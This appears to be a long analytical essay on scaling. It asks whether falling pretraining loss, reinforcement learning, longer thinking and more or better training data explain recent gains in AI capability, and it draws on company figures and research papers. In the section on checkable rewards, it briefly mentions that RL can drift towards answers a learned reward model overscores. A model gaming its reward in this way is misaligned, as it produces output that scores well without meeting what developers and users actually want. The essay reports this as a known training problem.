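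The AECI scores are easier to compare, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configuration. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect that difference. The AECI scores for o1 and o3 are close to their scores of 142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch AI's public index.

OpenAI's curve partly supports the 2024 reports. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Apart from GPT-4.5, loss hardly changed for almost three years after GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4. This doesn't show that scaling had stopped working, because OpenAI mostly wasn't releasing larger models, and loss fell when it did.

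### Equal loss, unequal scores

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differ by only 0.002. Anthropic's scores rose 10.5 points in eight months across three successive Sonnet models, while loss stayed at 0.279. Something other than better text prediction produced these gains, and the obvious candidate is the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to turn its base models into reasoning models.

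A difference of 0.002 is probably too small to interpret, so it is safer to treat GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as equal. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists several choices that can worsen a model's measured loss without making the finished product weaker, including how developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of training, extra training objectives, and test text formatted differently from the training text.

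A model with lower loss can even score lower on capability. GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code is 0.026 lower than o3's, but it scores 12 points lower on AECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan uses this comparison against Pachocki's proposal, arguing that a limit based on loss alone would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

That comparison sets a large model without reasoning training against a smaller one with it, so it can't show whether size helped. GPT-4o is a better match for GPT-4.5, since neither writes a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-4.5, released nine months after GPT-4o, has a loss 0.028 lower and an AECI score 10 points higher. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training is 6 points a year, so this was a faster gain than usual. Some of it may come from newer data and better fine-tuning, and the index covers knowledge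 as well as reasoning. Still, GPT-4.5, which people cite as proof of a plateau, was clearly better than its predecessor of the same kind. It compared poorly with o1, which had already gained more at lower cost from a base like GPT-4o's.

So general capability kept rising while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. The acceleration on the mathematics index in particular is hard to reconcile with a general stall in reasoning.

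The 2026 Claude models show the same loose relation between loss and score. AECI rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but loss fell by 0.002 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. Anthropic's unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Over longer periods, scores do rise as loss falls, and the model with the lowest loss, from November, also has the highest score. However, Anthropic was changing RL and pretraining at the same time for all these models.

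### The steep fall of 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

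Pachocki connects this fall in loss to a sudden change in mathematical ability. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, the new model started producing groundbreaking results, one after another. He also reports that new cybersecurity abilities appeared below 0.8, and admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

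This is the strongest case that better pretraining improved reasoning at the frontier. Open research problems require long chains of dependent steps, and models can't saturate them as they can a school mathematics test. OpenAI's earlier models also had RL and long chains of thought, so those methods by themselves had not been enough. But Pachocki doesn't say that OpenAI kept RL and inference compute fixed when it changed the base model, so any of the three could have made the difference. The value 0.76 also describes only one model, and OpenAI could have reached the same results at 0.78 with more RL or missed them at 0.74 with less.

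Another OpenAI finding separates the effect of pretraining a little better. As loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Kaplan accepts this finding, according to 机器之心, though he disagrees with Pachocki about its implications for safety. Extra thinking time can't explain the improvement, but RL could explain part of it, since RL also changes the parameters the model uses when it answers directly.

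### Could the fall be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement, which could happen in several ways.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o used a newer tokeniser than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If the new tokeniser cut the test code into, say, 3% fewer tokens, the same total error would be spread over fewer predictions and the loss per token would rise by about 3%. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to roughly 0.877 on the old tokeniser, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide a real improvement. The switch can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again, to one with shorter tokens.

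OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Chance has less effect on comparisons between models, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all. A bigger concern is that the text is code. Pachocki notes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. Recent models could have the opposite problem. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data during 2026, or added code that resembles its own, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on ordinary text. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same models' loss on general text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a broader objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

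Anthropic's figures offer a partial check on OpenAI's because they come from a different company and test. 机器之心 describes a sharp drop in 2026 there too, but its numbers are less dramatic. Loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, with a model called Mythos Preview, and then to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. That is a fall of about 0.025 a year in the first period and 0.022 a year in the second. The recent rate is higher than the earlier one only if the unreleased November model is counted, and then it is about 0.043 a year, less than twice the earlier rate. The list has no models between February 2025 and April 2026, so the rate could have changed during that gap. But these numbers show nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold change, so most of that change probably has causes specific to OpenAI or its test.

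### Why did the capability index not speed up as much?

METR compared the ECI with the loss curve and found that the ECI had not accelerated along with it, as it should have if lower loss made models more capable at a constant rate. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the bend, and that the ECI did not accelerate nearly as much.

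The AECI scores in the table support the same conclusion. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 a year, while loss was flat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra they gained 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, while loss fell by 0.141. The comparison is rough because loss was still flat for the first part of the second period. But if scores had risen as much for a given drop in loss as they did from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the fall from o3 to Astra would have added about 50 points even without RL.

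One possible reason is that RL produced most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 and then slowed, while better pretraining took over and kept overall progress at about the same pace. Another is that the ECI doesn't measure the new abilities well. It is built from benchmarks that existing models partly solve, so an ability to settle open mathematical problems may add little to the score. A 10-point gain at 130 also may not mean the same improvement as a 10-point gain at 170. A third possibility is that the fall in loss may be partly specific to code. These explanations have very different implications for scaling. The published data can't distinguish between them, but applying the same RL to an old and a new base model would.

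The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, gives a reason to look at each company separately. On the public ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL could also explain Anthropic's acceleration, a year after OpenAI's. If so, part of the 30-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 comes from RL, even though the loss also fell.

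### Was the fall due to scaling?

Even if the 2026 fall in loss is real and improved reasoning, it doesn't support scaling size and data alone unless larger models and more text caused it. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, with AI contributing meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute.

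gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a less surprising account of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than it had used for a single model, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. On this view, the rate since February is a backlog clearing. The average since GPT-4o, about 0.057 a year, would then be a better estimate of OpenAI's underlying pace.

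We can't tell from the loss figures how much extra compute was used. In the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss above the floor. Suppose the same proportion holds for OpenAI's code and that scaling alone took the loss from 0.904 to 0.761. That would require about 18 times the compute if the floor were 0.5, and about 3,000 times if it were 0.7. Nobody knows the floor, so a moderate increase in scale could explain the whole fall, or scale could explain very little of it.

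The evidence for Anthropic is better, and most of it suggests that its models improved for reasons other than scale. Sam McCandlish states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan explains that algorithmic progress now accounts for most gains in capability, so total training compute is a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. A year earlier, Transformer had described a run ten times that size as the natural next step for GPT-5.

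An older pair of models shows the same pattern on a small scale, with better training more than making up for a smaller size class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, has a loss of 0.279, against 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the previous generation, released only a few months earlier.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such improvements help. They trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, better model design as much as a 3.7-fold increase, and the two together as much as an increase of about 44-fold. Their budget was ten million times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, and they suspect that data quality matters less for large models. They also argue that much of the value of better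 model design comes from making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for producing synthetic data and for RL. McCandlish's figure covers individual training runs and leaves out the many experiments that led to them. It also doesn't cover OpenAI, whose 2026 models may owe more to size. For Anthropic, at least, the recent fall in loss is evidence that pretraining can still improve, but only weak evidence that making models larger improves it.

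## How much did reinforcement learning and longer thinking add?

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of o1's 15-point lead over GPT-4o on AECI, partly by improving the model's reasoning and partly by making longer thinking worthwhile. The two effects are hard to separate because the training also produces the longer thinking.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

RL for reasoning works best on problems with checkable answers, such as a number or code that can be run against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the practical reasons: a checking program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute and is hard to exploit. The alternative is a second model trained on human judgements. Its scores only approximate what people want, and RL can drift towards answers that this model scores too highly. Developers still need such models for open-ended requests,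 where no program can decide whether an answer was helpful.

Take the bottle problem again, and suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two end in 36. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. A common algorithm called GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, and it limits how far one update can go. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The same procedure can train a model to call tools.

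Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so RL also reinforces any unnecessary steps in an attempt that succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

### Why the working gets longer

The basic reward depends on the answer, not the length of the working. But the model is more likely to reach the correct answer, 36, when it checks its subtraction, finds a mistake and starts again. RL therefore makes checking and restarting more common, and both use extra tokens.

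The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model and gave it no examples of human reasoning. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reconsidering its work.

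*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released R1 in several further stages. Training on a small set of readable examples lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, another round of RL brought it back to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. R1-Zero, which learned from checked answers alone, therefore already had almost all of R1's ability on AIME.

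### One long attempt or many short ones

Developers can use inference compute to let a model reason for longer or to run several attempts in parallel. The simplest way to combine parallel attempts is to take the most common final answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, reports 2024 AIME results for both longer reasoning and parallel attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Majority of 64 attempts |
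|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right in 40% of attempts and its mistakes are scattered over many numbers, the vote will almost always be right. If half of the attempts give the same wrong answer, more attempts only make that answer more certain to win. Repeated sampling did not match the gains from RL and the longer reasoning that came with it. Majority voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, and a single attempt by o1 scored 61 points higher than that vote.

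Ranking attempts with a trained scoring model can improve results more than voting does. When OpenAI ranked 1,000 attempts per problem this way, o1's result rose to 93%. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submitting programs at random would have earned 156 points, and OpenAI's selection method earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, so it could write programs good enough for gold, but OpenAI's method could not reliably pick them out.

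### Ord's two slopes

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) scales poorly and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think longer. In one early comparison between a base model and a reasoning model, RL raised accuracy somewhat at a fixed answer length, but making the answers about thirty times longer raised it much more.

Ord compared the returns using the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. The o1 charts plot accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis appears to cover a factor of about 100.

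| What increases | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking by o1 | 100 times | about 20% to 80% |
| RL for o1 | 100 times | about 33% to 66% |
| RL from early o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% |

Ord found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute also raises scores from about 20% to 80% on many other reasoning benchmarks, though some combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier. Scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, and going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. In log-odds, a scale that straightens a standard S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase adds about 1.4 for inference compute and 0.7 to 0.8 for RL, so the ratio is not just an effect of where the scores lie on the curve.

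At first, developers could scale up RL at little extra cost because they had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. But xAI indicated that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase in RL from that level would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5. Longer thinking instead adds to the developer's cost for every answer.

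These slopes come from a few company charts, and the RL estimate depends on a single mathematics competition. They also cover only the effect of added compute, not better methods. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-5, but they had better pretraining as well as further RL, so we can't tell from them whether Ord was right about RL.

### Turning thinking into training data

One reply to Ord is that developers don't always have to repeat long thinking. *Primers • OpenAI o1*, an online guide, describes a "data flywheel" in which a model searches at length for a correct answer and the developer keeps the working as a training example. A later model can then start from the working that the earlier one had to search for.

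While building R1, DeepSeek sampled answers from an intermediate version, discarded the poor ones and trained on the rest. The R1-Distill models, which were trained on R1's output, reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models. Reinforcement learning works similarly, since every training step uses inference to generate answers and then reinforces the successful ones.

This weakens the claim that inference compute helps only with the answer it is spent on, at least in mathematics and programming, where a checker can remove bad solutions. It has less effect on the slopes. Small models trained on R1's output learn from a stronger model, so their success doesn't show that R1 could keep improving by repeatedly training on its own output.

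### A ceiling that developers can raise

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL directly. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C increases:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's preferred recipe in one comparison, a model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times Cmid and 99% at ten times Cmid. Extra RL on the same problems beyond that point can add only the remaining 1%.

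Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the next 50,000. The best of the recipes compared had an estimated ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs.

The ceiling depends on how RL is done. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing up to 32,000 output tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Many other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling.

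A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 expert components and uses 17 billion parameters for each token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. The two models differ in design as well as size, so size may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests scaling and RL complement each other. It also complicates Ord's picture in both directions, because the returns for a given model and set of problems eventually run out altogether, but a better recipe or a stronger base model can raise the limit.

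### Does RL create ability or bring it out?

If RL can only reinforce attempts that succeed, perhaps it never teaches a model anything that the base model couldn't already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. When each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

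A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is called pass@k. In practice, researchers don't know the model's true success rate, so they sample more than k attempts and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

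RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. If RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RL did better on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. But the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. For programming and visual tasks, the starting models had already had some further training. In one experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

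| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes good solutions easier to sample but doesn't produce new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's reasoning steps did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

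The narrowing is not consistent across RL algorithms. When the team compared six of them on the same test problems, three ended with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. Some of the evidence that the base model already "contained" the RL model's solutions is also limited. One analysis, which measured the probability the base model assigned to those solutions, used only two AIME problems.

Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 attempts per AIME problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, they read the working on the hardest problems that the models had solved. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, the base model had at least one sound solution to five, and the RL model to four. The pattern was similar on coding problems, where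 a program that passes a full set of tests is much harder to produce by luck, so guessing probably doesn't explain the main result.

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts is correct, which is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since it might solve the problem on its ten-thousandth attempt. But even random typing would eventually solve every problem, so we can't use pass@k to determine how rare a solution has to be before we should say that RL created the ability to find it.

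### What RL needs from pretraining

Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities after RL training. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, with measures to keep training stable and the answers varied. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. The choice of problems and the measures to preserve variety may matter more than the length of training.

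The most informative experiment controlled what the models had seen before RL began. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

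On problems of familiar length, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42%. These gains appeared when the RL problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, and disappeared when the RL problems were much harder. Earlier studies may therefore seem to contradict each other because they used different tasks, since pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics and programming well.

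A second experiment tested whether RL could transfer a skill to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL failed when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. With 1%, all of it simple two-operation examples, RL could extend the skill to problems with 20 operations. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on artificial problems, so these thresholds won't apply to commercial models. The experiment shows that RL can extend a very limited ability to much harder problems, but may fail if the model lacks that initial ability.

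*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) offers the explanation that RL improves simple skills the model can already practise, and the model combines them into solutions it could not produce before. This is plausible because success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 20% of the time will complete ten steps about once in ten million attempts. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed 60% of the time. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but no realistic value of k would have revealed the full solution.

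For long problems, then, bringing out an ability can be the same as creating one. In OpenAI's post on its loss curve, Pachocki firmly holds that RL brings out existing abilities, though he grants that new algorithms can blur the line between training phases. His view fits the results on familiar problems better than those on longer ones. In both sets of results, though, RL depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

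### The acceleration of 2024

If RL and longer thinking added so much, overall progress should have sped up when companies adopted them. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up by fitting two connected straight lines to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024, where the record's rate of increase goes from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI describes this as an acceleration of about 90%.

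The size of the change is uncertain, as the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI also did not compare its two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve. METR's measure of task length shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

Epoch AI connects the change to reasoning models mainly because the timing roughly coincides. But OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the change and more than three weeks after the end of that estimate's confidence interval. The record score had already begun to climb without reasoning models, from 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May. Something else, perhaps better data or training methods, must have started the acceleration.

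The record kept rising with reasoning models, reaching 135.2 with o1-preview, 142.3 with o1 three months later and 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Every model that set a new record after May 2024 had reasoning training.

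## Is there enough training data, and can better data replace more of it?

Text has not run out as of late 2026, but developers already train more than once on the text richest in code and science. Supply is a worry because web text grows by only 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Parameters and text should grow together, so four times the compute calls for twice the text.

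### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the supply of training text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. They estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they calculated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, has about 130 trillion.

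Much of this text is poor. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. They then multiplied the total by up to five, because developers can train on the same text several times, and estimated an "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens. That figure already includes repetition, so repeating text can't extend the supply beyond it.

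The demand side follows from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal run with C FLOP needs

D = √(20C/6)

tokens. That is 18 trillion for 10^26 FLOP, 58 trillion for 10^27, and about 400 trillion for 5 × 10^28, which would use up the stock.

The 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run out in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). The revised forecast gave a range of 2026 to 2032 with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio prescribes.

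The first of those dates has now arrived, and published training runs are well short of the stock. *Motif 3* used about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from a public collection by the chip company NVIDIA, according to *Motif 3* (2026). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion. The most detailed breakdown is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

| Type of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average passes |
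|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1.51 |
| Other languages, web | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.32 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Total | 13.7 | 23.8 | 1.73 |

Beam's developers trained on their code more than twice but left some of their non-English text unused. So they were short of the kinds of text that matter most for reasoning. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists good code and mathematical text among the scarcest kinds.

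The leading companies don't publish token counts. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Sam McCandlish says, each of those would have needed at most 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or 41 trillion at five times that ratio. Elon Musk's claim that AI training had used up basically all human knowledge, reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The claim would be closer to true of the easily downloaded part of the web, since 10% of Common Crawl is only 13 trillion tokens.

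A rough extrapolation suggests that developers will still reach the limit. A developer that started with Beam's 24 trillion tokens and doubled that amount every year would reach 300 trillion around 2030. A frontier laboratory may be starting with more.

### What is a second reading worth?

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text for several epochs (complete passes) helps, with diminishing returns. Its results led to the rule of thumb that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text.

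Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. If a model reads a billion tokens twice and reaches the loss it would have reached on 1.9 billion fresh ones, each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a fresh token. In experiments on models with 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens repeated in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. If the result carries over to large models, Beam has so far lost little by repeating data.

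Chai and Xiong predict that if the supply of training text is fixed, adding compute eventually makes the loss worse. With half a billion unique tokens, they predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. A larger model or more epochs would increase the loss, because the model increasingly memorises its training text. A fixed supply of text would therefore limit the useful size of a model.

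That cap depends on the training recipe, which Chai and Xiong held constant. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with a standard recipe on 200 million tokens, where a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed it by increasing weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

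Kim and colleagues did better still with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained from different random starting parameters. Three models of 300 million parameters each together beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of combining larger models with larger ensembles. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit without the need to run several models for every answer.

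Beam had nearly 70,000 times more unique text than these experiments, and the team's general benchmarks were easy. Kim and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, in which they continued training an existing model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on the full 73 billion. If anything like that holds at scale, a shortage of mathematical text is much less serious than it appears from the token counts.

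### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce nearly twice as much, 70 trillion words a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The difficulty with synthetic data is its quality. When researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the output gradually becomes more uniform and less like human writing, an effect known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces this effect. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence on synthetic data as mixed overall but promising where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, learned entirely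 from synthetic examples.

The R1-Distill models, which learned to reason from another model's checked solutions, have since added to the evidence that synthetic data works for mathematics and code. Synthetic data therefore works best in the subjects where good human text is scarcest, which helps in training models to reason.

### Rare skills and small models

Changing the mix of training text can also help without adding more text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that adding code stretched a limited supply of ordinary text by a further factor of two. Patel and Han's estimate that better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute is consistent with this. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a reason why the mix should matter and why improving it can substitute for a larger model.

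Their argument starts from the loss formula. Unlimited text removes the data term but leaves the size term, so a small model never catches up on some part of the text, however long it trains. Huang and colleagues wanted to know which part. They first studied a simplified model that learns several tasks at once and has room for only N features, the separate pieces of information it can represent. It keeps the N features with the highest utility:

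utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that in each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data. The first four features of the common task then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the best feature of the rare task has 0.05. A model with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, although it could easily have represented it, and a model with room for five begins to learn it.

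Each example of the rare task adjusts the small model's parameters in a useful direction. But the model still makes errors on common tasks, and the corrections for those errors overwrite what it has just learned, so it has to start again at the next rare example. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A larger model has mostly mastered the common tasks, so their corrections are weak and what it learns from rare examples accumulates.

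To test this in real language models, they pretrained open OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They added examples of two artificial tasks to the training data, which the models would not have met elsewhere. Each example had two tokens from a set of 100, followed by a label. In the comparison task, the label depended on which token ranked higher in a hidden order. In modular addition, each token stood for a number, and the label was their sum on a scale that wraps round like a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and they held back half for testing, so a model that had only memorised its training examples would fail.

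They varied how often the task examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch (the text a model processes between two adjustments) to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were much rarer, and could apply the rule to the held-back examples. On modular addition, only the larger models progressed from memorising examples to learning the general rule, and only when the task was frequent enough.

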